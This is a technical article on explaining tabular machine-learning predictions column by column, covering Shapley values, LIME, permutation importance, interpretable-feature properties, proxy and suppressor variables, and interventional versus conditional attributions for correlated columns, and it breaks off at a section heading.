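# Single input features as units of explanation for tabular models: when they work, when they fail, and what can replace them

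## How a model's prediction from a table is explained column by column

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain a prediction that a machine-learning model makes from a table. It gives each column a number, called an attribution, that measures how much the column raised or lowered the prediction. For example, a lender that scores loan applications might tell an applicant that income added 25 points to the score and savings added 15. Papers in the field often call a column a "feature" or "input feature".

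### Tables and the models that read them

Tabular data has one case per row and one variable per column. In the lender's table, each row is a past applicant, and the columns hold the applicant's age, income, savings and so on. The last column records whether the applicant repaid the loan. The model learns from these rows to predict whether new applicants will repay.

For decades, the default model for tabular data was the tree ensemble. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about columns (is income above 30,000? are savings below 2,000?), and every route through it ends in a prediction. A tree ensemble combines hundreds or thousands of these trees. Random forests average their predictions, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Anyone can explain a single tree's prediction by tracing the route that an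 applicant takes through it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that listing the routes through a thousand trees is little help.

Tabular foundation models have recently overtaken tree ensembles on the standard tests, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model of that name. These models are large neural networks trained in advance on many synthetic tables. They predict on a new table by reading its rows, without further training. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that foundation models matched or beat the others on most tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tree ensembles and conventional neural networks still did better on larger tables, and on tasks where the new rows come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The TabPFN-3.5 model, released three months later, narrowed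 those gaps.

Like the older models, TabPFN-3.5 is too complex to understand by reading its parameters, of which it has 220 million. The three standard explanation methods (Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance) need only a model's outputs, so in principle they apply to both old and new models.

### Why a column looks like a ready-made explanation

Software can also score the inputs of an image classifier, which are the brightness values of pixels. But people learn little from being told that the pixel in row 112 contributed 0.003 to the answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) says that pixel values "do not correspond to high-level concepts that humans easily understand". Researchers who explain image models therefore have to identify concepts such as stripes or wheels before they can score how much each one contributed.

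The columns of a table seem to provide ready-made units for explaining a model's predictions. Someone chose to record income, for example, and named that column before the model existed. Lundberg and colleagues describe tabular data as the kind where "features are individually meaningful". If that is true, explaining a prediction only requires scoring the columns, sorting them by score, and listing their names. Column-by-column explanation depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for many tables but bad for some.

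The bookkeeping is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

Suppose the lender's model gives half a point for every 1,000 of income. If the applicant earns 60,000 and the average applicant earns 40,000, income adds 10 points more to this applicant's score than to the average applicant's. This is the weight times the difference from the average. An attribution always measures a prediction against a baseline, meaning a reference prediction or a set of reference rows. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that the simpler method of multiplying the weight by the value also has an implicit baseline, an applicant with zero income.

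In a tree ensemble the effect of income can depend on savings, and there is no single weight to look up.

### Shapley values

Most column scores for such models are now based on a method from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's fair share is the profit he or she adds, averaged over the different sets of colleagues who might already be there. When the method is used to explain a prediction, the columns take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit.

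Suppose a lender's model uses two columns, income and savings. With neither column revealed, the score is 0. Income alone brings it to 20, savings alone to 10, and the two together to 40. The amount each column adds depends on the order in which they are revealed. If income comes first, it adds 20, and savings then add the remaining 20. If savings come first, they add 10, and income then adds 30. A column's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over both orders, which is 25 for income and 15 for savings.

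| Order of arrival | Income adds | Savings add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Savings, then income | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The two columns separately account for only 30 of the 40 points. The other 10 appear when both are present, and the average splits them evenly, 5 to each column. The 25 for income therefore combines 20 points from income alone with 5 from its joint effect with savings, but a reader who sees only the 25 cannot tell how it divides. Lundberg and colleagues extend the method to report joint effects for pairs of columns, but this produces a whole grid of numbers for each prediction.

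For any number of columns $d$, the Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all columns and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out column $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule for what the model predicts when only the columns in $S$ are available. The bracket is therefore what column $i$ adds to the columns in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those columns come before $i$. With two columns both fractions are one half, as in the table. With three, column $i$ arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two columns is its sole predecessor in a sixth.

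Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, list four properties that the formula guarantees:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Two columns that add the same amount to every possible set of other columns get the same attribution.
- A column that never changes the value function gets zero.
- If one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. (For an ensemble that adds up its trees, this means that an analyst can explain the trees one by one and total the results.)

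Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. The lender's example shows why. Its value function is a sum of three pieces: 20 points that appear whenever income is present, 10 that appear whenever savings are present, and 10 that appear only when both are. Savings do nothing in the income piece, so income must get all 20 points, and by the same reasoning savings must get all 10 in the savings piece. The two columns are interchangeable in the joint piece, so each must get 5. Income again gets 25 in total and savings 15, and the properties left no choice at any step. Every value function breaks down into pieces of this kind in exactly one way, although some may be negative.

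*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this result to a wide audience and gave the method its common name, SHAP, which is also the name of its most popular software. The paper also added consistency, a property that matters for comparing models. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a column contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other columns are, the column's attribution does not fall.

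The uniqueness proof applies only after somebody has chosen a value function. Most models cannot accept a row with blanks in it, so the value function must fill in the missing columns. An *interventional* value function fills them with values from other rows, regardless of what is already present, while a *conditional* one uses values that are likely given what is present. The two give different attributions when columns are correlated. The baseline is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two columns, and a row where both equal 1, so the prediction is 1. Against a baseline row of (0, 0), each column gets an attribution of one half. Against a baseline row of (1, 0), the first column gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a list of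 attributions.

The other practical problem is computation time. The formula needs the value function for every subset of columns, and 20 columns have over a million subsets. Sarpong and Commey treat exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that size. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation but adds sampling noise. For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues developed a faster method, TreeSHAP, that uses the structure of the trees and needs no sampling. They estimated that methods without this speedup would have needed almost two days of processor time to give stable results on one of their datasets, a table of kidney patients with 333 columns.

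### LIME and permutation importance

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", a year before SHAP. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case in question, switching parts of the input off at random. It runs the model on every copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a small linear model, with a cap on the number of terms, to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. This assumes that the original model is nearly linear close to the case. Where it is sharply nonlinear even at close range, no linear approximation is faithful, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The random copies add further uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with one particular way of weighting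 the copies, the same kind of regression returns Shapley values, which SHAP uses as its scores. LIME weights the copies by rule of thumb instead, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a column. The analyst shuffles only that column among the rows, so that every applicant gets some other applicant's income, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for any model as the average error after shuffling divided by the average error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles without the column's information, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the column for its accuracy. Several columns can also be shuffled together. Unlike an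 attribution, the ratio does not show whether a high income raises or lowers the score. Fisher and colleagues also stress that two equally accurate models can rely on different columns, so a high ratio for one model is weak evidence about the world.

### One prediction or the whole model

LIME and the Shapley values described above give *local* explanations, which cover the prediction for one row. Permutation importance is *global* because it describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. People often confuse the two, and this does harm. An applicant turned down because of an unusual debt can't learn why from a chart that ranks debt ninth across all customers. An auditor also can't conclude from one applicant's explanation that the model generally ignores age.

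Local explanations can be combined into a global one. Lundberg and colleagues computed Shapley values for every person in a US mortality dataset with 14,407 people and 79 columns, and plotted them all instead of averaging them. The plots showed risk factors that are rare in the population but have a large effect on the people who have them. Averaging hides these factors, because a column that moves the score by 50 points for one person in a hundred has the same average effect as a column that moves everyone's score by half a point.

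### Faithful and useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, whether or not it is also true of the world. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If a model relies on this correlation, an explanation that ranks the ID number first is faithful, even though ID numbers don't cause disease.

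An explanation is useful if it measurably helps a particular person with a particular task, so we have to specify both before we can test its usefulness. The ID-number explanation is very useful to the developer, who now knows that the data contain a leak, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know what is wrong with them.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful. The weights of a linear model with a thousand columns are perfectly faithful, because they are the model, but Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from them. Shorter lists can fail too. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw clear column weights were worse at detecting a faulty model than people who saw only a black box.

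Asking people whether an explanation convinces them does not help either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. It gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, in a setting with legal consequences, which may be worse than having no explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) warns generally that explanations constructed after the fact can be misleading, unstable or manipulated. There is also no settled way to test for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different measures can rank the same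 two explanations in opposite order.

### Columns, groups and concepts

The players in the Shapley formula don't have to be columns. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that the inputs people see in an explanation may need to differ from the ones the model uses. The *unit of explanation* is whatever an explanation gives credit to, and for tables there are three candidates.

The default unit of explanation is a single column. A *group* is a set of columns that share one attribution. The lender could treat income and savings as "finances" and give the group all 40 points, without having to divide the 10 that come from the two columns jointly. A *concept* is a property that people in the domain have a name for, defined over one or more columns and often over particular ranges of their values. Karolczak and Stefanowski, who argue against raw columns as the basic unit, give the example of financial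 instability, which they define as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with a debt above $5,000. This concept applies only to some applicants, whereas a group made up of income and debt would cover every applicant in the table.

Anyone producing or judging an explanation should first ask whether each column means something on its own to the people who will read the explanation. They should then look at correlation and encoding, because a column with a clear name can still get a misleading score if it is correlated with other columns or if the model received it in an altered form. They should choose the unit of explanation only after both steps, which show which columns can stand alone and which belong together. Finally, they should check the explanation against the model for faithfulness and with its readers for usefulness. Groups and concepts need the same checks as the columns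 they replace. Concepts probably need them most, because a familiar name is convincing whether or not the model computes anything like it.

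## Judging whether a column means something on its own

The analyst first decides who will read the explanation, because a column that is clear to one person can baffle another. The analyst then checks how each column is presented, such as its name, its units and the source of its values, and how it behaves in the data. A column with a clear name can still fail the checks on its behavior.

### Who will read the explanation

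*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) sorts readers by what they want to do. Developers want to make the model more accurate and usually want to see the columns as the model receives them. Decision makers, such as doctors and social workers, use predictions to act on cases. Most know their field well but not machine learning. Affected people, such as rejected loan applicants, often know neither. Auditors vary, since a computer scientist checking a model for fairness may want the model-ready columns and a policy specialist may not.

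Readers of an explanation also have different questions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who wants to delete unused columns and needs to know which ones the model uses. A regulator wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician wants to be sure that a clinical model doesn't rely on columns with no biological relevance. Most attribution methods address only the developer's question, and according to Haufe and colleagues, no current method can answer all three.

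### Seven properties to check

Zytek and colleagues split the vague idea of an "interpretable feature" into separate properties. The table lists the seven that matter most to people outside machine learning. Most of the examples come from Zytek and colleagues' work.

| Property | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readers know what the name refers to | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording is what readers would naturally use | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
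| Understandable | The value is a real-world quantity that readers can reason about | Income of $50,000 | Income of 0.67, after rescaling |
| Meaningful | Readers have reason to think the column is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Parents' missing birth dates, for a child's risk of abuse |
| Abstract concept | The column combines several measurements into an idea that readers already use | Participation in an online course | Hours of video watched |
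| Trackable | Readers can trace the value back to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the recording | A filled-in value that looks like a real one |
| Simulatable | Readers could recalculate the value themselves | Total miles travelled per year | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

The income example comes from MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a lecture based on the same taxonomy.

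A column must at least be readable, but few readers need all seven properties. Hours of video watched, for instance, is a good column although it is not an abstract concept. Human-worded columns are always readable, and simulatable columns are always trackable. A trackable column may not be simulatable, though. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

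Whether a column is meaningful depends on what readers believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Developers care instead about whether a column is predictive, meaning it correlates with the outcome. Car colour could predict top speed if fast cars happened to come in similar colours, but few people would find that meaningful. Zytek and colleagues note that removing every column that looks irrelevant stops the model from finding real patterns that nobody expected.

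Abstract concepts can also hide a feature's effect. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the risk score of Black defendants. If a developer folded race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation would no longer show race's effect. An auditor therefore needs to see which features went into a concept, even when a decision maker doesn't.

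Researchers have rarely defined interpretable features this specifically. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 machine learning papers, published since 2015, that mentioned interpretable features or an equivalent term. Only 30 defined the property, even briefly, or offered a way to measure it. Seven of those defined interpretable features as ones that people had chosen or designed, or ones similar to those. Only one paper measured interpretability with users. In that study, 35 people were given each feature's definition and formula and asked to calculate its value for new data, which directly tests whether a column is simulatable.

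### Where readers got stuck in practice

The taxonomy grew out of five projects in which the researchers explained models to experts in other fields. The most detailed account covers child welfare screening, where social workers decide whether a report of possible abuse needs an investigation. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts the result to a score from 1 to 20. The model was a lasso regression, a linear model that gives many columns a weight of zero. It had 461 columns, including ages, past referrals and court involvement.

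Most of the confusion and distrust came from this model's columns, not from the model itself or the type of explanation. The model should have been easy to explain by the usual standards, since it was linear and people had chosen its columns and described them in plain English. One screener saw that two missing parental birth dates had significantly lowered a child's risk score, and commented, "which I can't imagine is protective". Others struggled with phrases such as "role of child is sibling: FALSE", or couldn't see what food aid had to do with abuse.

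The formal study with screeners had only 13 participants and used synthetic values for the columns. It recorded comments and ratings but did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. It is good evidence of where readers get stuck, but not of how much this harms their work. Restricting a model to interpretable columns may reduce its performance only slightly. Zytek told RTInsights, in *MIT Researchers Create Explanation Taxonomy to ML Models*, that the team had retrained the child welfare model this way and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible".

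In one project, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience reviewed a model's predictions of complications after cardiac surgery. The model's inputs were summaries of vital signs, such as the mean pulse, and the clinicians found some of these harder to interpret than the original recordings. A mean pulse of 80 can come from a steady 80 or from a swing between 50 and 110, and a clinician would treat those patients differently. The researchers responded by showing the recordings alongside the attributions.

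Security analysts also preferred raw data. Their model was built to detect infected computers that try long lists of machine-generated web addresses until one connects them to an attacker. Its columns included the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the addresses, but an analyst has to investigate the specific addresses in the logs to confirm an attack.

In online education, by contrast, the most useful columns combined many measurements into concepts such as participation. The right level of detail seems to depend on what readers will do next. An analyst who has to open the logs anyway needs to know which lines to read, whereas an instructor with hundreds of students needs a summary.

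### Whether a column can change alone, and in which direction

The taxonomy mostly covers whether people can understand a column's name and value. A column can have all the right properties and still be a poor unit of explanation because of how it relates to the other columns or to the outcome. Four further tests cover these relationships.

People who read an attribution for one column tend to imagine that column changing while everything else stays the same. In the child welfare model, some columns could not change alone. It had a column for the child's age and separate yes-or-no columns for age groups, such as under 1 and between 1 and 3. A child who turns 5 can't remain in the group between 1 and 3. An explanation might also give an age group a large attribution and age itself almost none, which looks like a contradiction. Zytek and colleagues merged the related columns for display and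 added up their attributions.

An analyst can test a column by trying to describe two real cases that differ only in that column. Sometimes this is impossible because the column is arithmetically linked to others, as with age and age groups, or a total and its parts. The column then fails the test and should be shown with the columns it is linked to. If such a pair is possible but rare, such as two applicants with the same high income and very different savings, the columns are correlated, and their attributions depend on the choice of value function.

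The next test is whether the column pushes predictions in the same direction for everyone. Suppose that in a lender's model, a long loan adds 5 points to the scores of low-income applicants, because the monthly payments are smaller, but subtracts 5 from the scores of high-income applicants. If the two groups are the same size, the average attribution of a long loan is zero, even though it changes every score. Plotting the column's attribution against its value for every row reveals this. When rows with the same value have attributions of opposite sign, the effect depends on another column, so loan length alone can't explain it.

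A U-shaped effect is a less serious problem. Very low and very high blood pressure can both raise a patient's risk, so "blood pressure increases risk" is a bad summary. But the column can still be understood on its own if the explanation gives the patient's reading and plots risk against blood pressure.

### Whether a column measures what its name suggests

Many columns are proxies for something harder to measure. A well-known example is health cost as a proxy for health need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Its inputs are a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total costs for the following year, and health systems treat that prediction as a measure of need.

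Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and the way doctors and the health system treat Black patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

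Column scores would not have exposed the problem, which was treating low cost as good health. An explanation that attributed a patient's lower score to low past costs could be entirely faithful to the model. The model also predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues trace the bias to the target. They trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The target column therefore needs the same scrutiny as the inputs, even though it never appears in a list of attributions.

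Input columns can mislead in the same way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These identify people who use a lot of health care and are not themselves relevant to strokes. A patient who learned that sinusitis had raised their predicted risk would draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation. The missing birth dates in the child welfare model may be similar. Perhaps they are most common in families the agency has rarely dealt with, although the researchers did not establish this.

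A column's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same diagnosis code can refer to different things in different hospitals or periods. It recommends asking whether the data represent the people and conditions they describe both at the time of collection and at the time of use. For a single column, this means finding out who recorded the value, why, and whose cases they missed. It also helps to compare the column with an independent measurement, as when Obermeyer and colleagues checked risk scores against blood pressure and blood sugar results.

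### Suppressors

A column can measure exactly what its name suggests, and affect the prediction, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a model calculates the net weight of a shipment by subtracting the container's weight from the gross weight, and container weight is unrelated to net weight. For one shipment, the gross weight is 4 kg above average and the container is 3 kg above average. The model is linear, so the attributions are +4 for gross weight and −3 for container weight. They add up to +1 because the contents are 1 kg heavier than average.

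Suppose also that the packers choose containers without regard to the contents. Container weight on its own then carries no information about net weight. It still gets a large attribution because gross weight includes the container, and the model has to subtract the container's weight to get net weight. A column that is unrelated to the outcome but useful for removing noise from another column is called a suppressor.

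Heavy containers tend to hold less among shipments with the same gross weight, but not among shipments in general. Someone who sees the −3 might miss this distinction.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model can detect the disease better by comparing each patient's reading with what is usual for their age. Age then gets an attribution, and a doctor may wrongly infer that the disease is more common at some ages than others.

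Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how widespread the problem is among explanation methods. They used a model with two columns and an outcome $y$ that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first column, $x_1$, is the outcome plus noise. The second, $x_2$, is only noise, but it has a correlation of $c$ with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best possible classifier has the weights

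$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. The suppressor's weight is zero only if $c$ is zero. It can also exceed the weight of the informative column. With a correlation of 0.8 and $s_1$ three times as large as $s_2$, it is 2.4 times as large. Keeping only the top-ranked columns therefore doesn't reliably remove suppressors.

Interventional Shapley values for this classifier are $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, so the suppressor gets a nonzero attribution whenever $c$ and $x_2$ are nonzero. LIME approximately recovers the same weights. Permutation importance gives the suppressor a score of $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, because shuffling it leaves the noise in the first column uncorrected.

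Conditional Shapley values do not solve the problem either. In the shipment example, suppose the weights of contents and containers follow bell curves of equal width. Given only a gross weight 4 kg above average, the best guess is that half of the excess is contents, so the expected net weight is 2 kg above average. Given only the container weight, the expected net weight is average. Given both columns, it is 1 kg above average. Averaging over the two orders in which the columns can be added gives +1.5 for gross weight and −0.5 for the container, so the suppressor's attribution is smaller than before but still not zero.

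The usual defence of these scores is that they accurately describe the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right value function depends on whether an application calls for faithfulness to the model or to the data. As a description of the model, −3 is correct, since adding 1 kg to the container entry lowers the output by 1 kg. An engineer who suspects that the container scale is faulty needs this information, because a 3 kg error on the scale becomes a 3 kg error in the net weight.

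Haufe and colleagues object to the other uses of such scores, including checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and deciding where to intervene. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. In the shipping example, the output is statistically independent of container weight. If a packer moves the same goods to a container 3 kg heavier, the gross weight also rises by 3 kg and the prediction stays the same. The −3 is the change in the prediction when someone edits only the container weight in the table, leaving gross weight unchanged.

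Each side is right about the question it is asking. But most readers outside the development team want to know about shipments or patients, and for them a suppressor doesn't work as a unit of explanation on its own, because its attribution makes sense only alongside the column it corrects.

This matters most for auditors. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using a link between sex and the outcome in its training data, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another column, such as a test biased against women. Removing that influence would make the predictions less dependent on sex. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the attribution alone, and also has to examine how the predictions vary with sex and how sex is related to the other columns and to the outcome.

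A simple screen compares each column's association with the outcome to the column's attributions. A large attribution with almost no association is a warning sign. The Pattern method builds this check into its score, which is the covariance between a column and the model's output. That covariance is zero for container weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Its method credited fewer irrelevant inputs than the alternatives, but the benchmark consisted of synthetic images, not tables.

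The screen can also raise false alarms. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with failure, but together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues count a column as important only if it is associated with the outcome on its own, so their definition would exclude both switches. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear case, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome. A flagged column therefore needs a closer look before anyone decides whether to delete it.

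### Columns that usually pass, and when they stop passing

Age passes most of these tests for most readers. They know what it means, its units are familiar, and records of it are usually accurate. It fails if the explanation shows a rescaled value, if the table also contains age groups, or if the model uses age mainly to adjust another column, as in the blood pressure example. There, the doctor needs to see blood pressure relative to what is normal for the patient's age.

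Clinicians can interpret a blood pressure column on its own because they know what a reading of 150 implies. A patient may also need the normal range. The column becomes less reliable when it averages readings over a long operation, or when software fills in missing readings without marking them. In another project by Zytek and colleagues, experts who monitored satellites ran into unmarked filled-in values and asked the researchers to show which values were real.

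Established clinical scores often mean something on their own because doctors already reason with them, even though each one combines several measurements. But a score can include a factor that isn't clear from its name. The standard estimate of kidney function (eGFR) has included an adjustment for race. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that the adjustment implied that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people, which could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. A model that uses such a score takes in race through a column called kidney function, even if the table has no race column.

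The definition of a score can also change. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should no longer use race to interpret lung tests. If a table contains interpreted results from before and after such a change, the same value can mean different things in different rows. The analyst then has to recalculate the older results or treat the two periods as separate columns.

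## Explaining predictions when columns are correlated

When columns are correlated, Shapley values depend heavily on whether the software fills in missing columns by the interventional or the conditional rule. A column can get nearly half the credit under one rule and none under the other.

### Two ways to fill in missing columns

Suppose the software knows that a loan applicant is 20 years old and has to fill in the applicant's years of work experience. The interventional rule copies the experience of other applicants picked at random, some of whom have worked for 25 years. The conditional rule uses only values that are likely for a 20-year-old. Under both rules, the model scores many completed rows and the software averages the results:

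$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the set of known columns, $x_S$ is the applicant's values in those columns, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the values the software has to fill in for the other columns. In the first formula, the software draws these values from the whole population, while in the second it draws them from people who share the applicant's known values.

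*DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of survival over time, describes interventional values as showing what the model would predict if someone set a column to a certain value, and conditional values as showing what it would predict for a realistic case with that value. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real rows lie.

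### A column that the model never reads

Suppose a model takes two columns, returns the first and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both columns follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. For a person with the values (2, 2), the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0, which leaves a difference of 2 to divide between the columns.

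| Known columns | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional rule ignores it and fills in $x_1$ from the whole population, which averages 0. The conditional rule uses it to estimate $x_1$, and for these columns the best estimate is 0.9 times $x_2$, or 1.8. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the general formula for normally distributed columns:

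$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ holds the columns' means and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. The conditional Shapley values are the averages over the two orders of arrival:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.8) = 1.1 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0.9$$

The interventional values are 2 and 0, whereas the conditional rule gives 45% of the credit to a column that the model never reads. For any correlation $\rho$, the unused column gets $\rho x_2 / 2$ and the other gets the rest. The two columns don't always share the credit. A person with the values (2, −2) gets 2.9 for the first column and −0.9 for the second, because a low $x_2$ suggests a low $x_1$, and the first column's credit has to offset that.

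This doesn't break Shapley's property that a column which changes nothing gets zero, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The property is about the value function, and learning $x_2$ changes the conditional value function from 0 to 1.8, even though $x_2$ never changes the model's output.

### Three models that always agree

Now suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both have a mean of 0. Three models compute $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_2$. They make the same prediction for every row that can occur, such as 2 when $x_1 = 1$.

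| Model | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

In a linear model, a column's interventional attribution is its weight times its value's distance from the mean, so it depends on how the model divides weight between the copies. The conditional attributions are the same for all three models. Either copy provides the same information as both, so whichever comes first in an ordering contributes 2 and the other contributes 0. Each copy comes first in half the orderings, so each gets an attribution of 1.

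We cannot tell from the training data which of these models is correct. The training method determines which one we get. A lasso regression tends to keep one of several correlated columns and drop the others, while other methods spread the weight across them. The interventional attributions accurately reflect this choice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about the columns.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, found the same pattern in gradient-boosted trees. Their bike-rental data had columns for temperature and "feels like" temperature, with a correlation of 0.99. Their census data had weekly working time in both hours and minutes. They averaged the sizes of the attributions over 100 predictions. TreeSHAP and four methods that ignore correlation gave temperature far more credit than "feels like" temperature, and gave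 minutes none. A conditional method gave the two temperatures similar scores. It also credited both hours and minutes, but not equally, whereas an exact calculation would have given them equal credit.

### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income and savings may affect each other or share a cause, but the numbers entered for them affect only the model's output. Finding out what one input does therefore means changing it and leaving the others alone, as the interventional formula describes.

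Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then simplified the calculation by assuming that columns were independent. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined by the simplified calculation. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, formalize the same intuition as a requirement called Dummy, under which a column must get zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. They trained a lasso regression on data from 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten columns, but conditional attributions were also nonzero for the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry most about fairness audits, where a model that ignores a protected characteristic could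 appear to use it.

### Rows that could not exist

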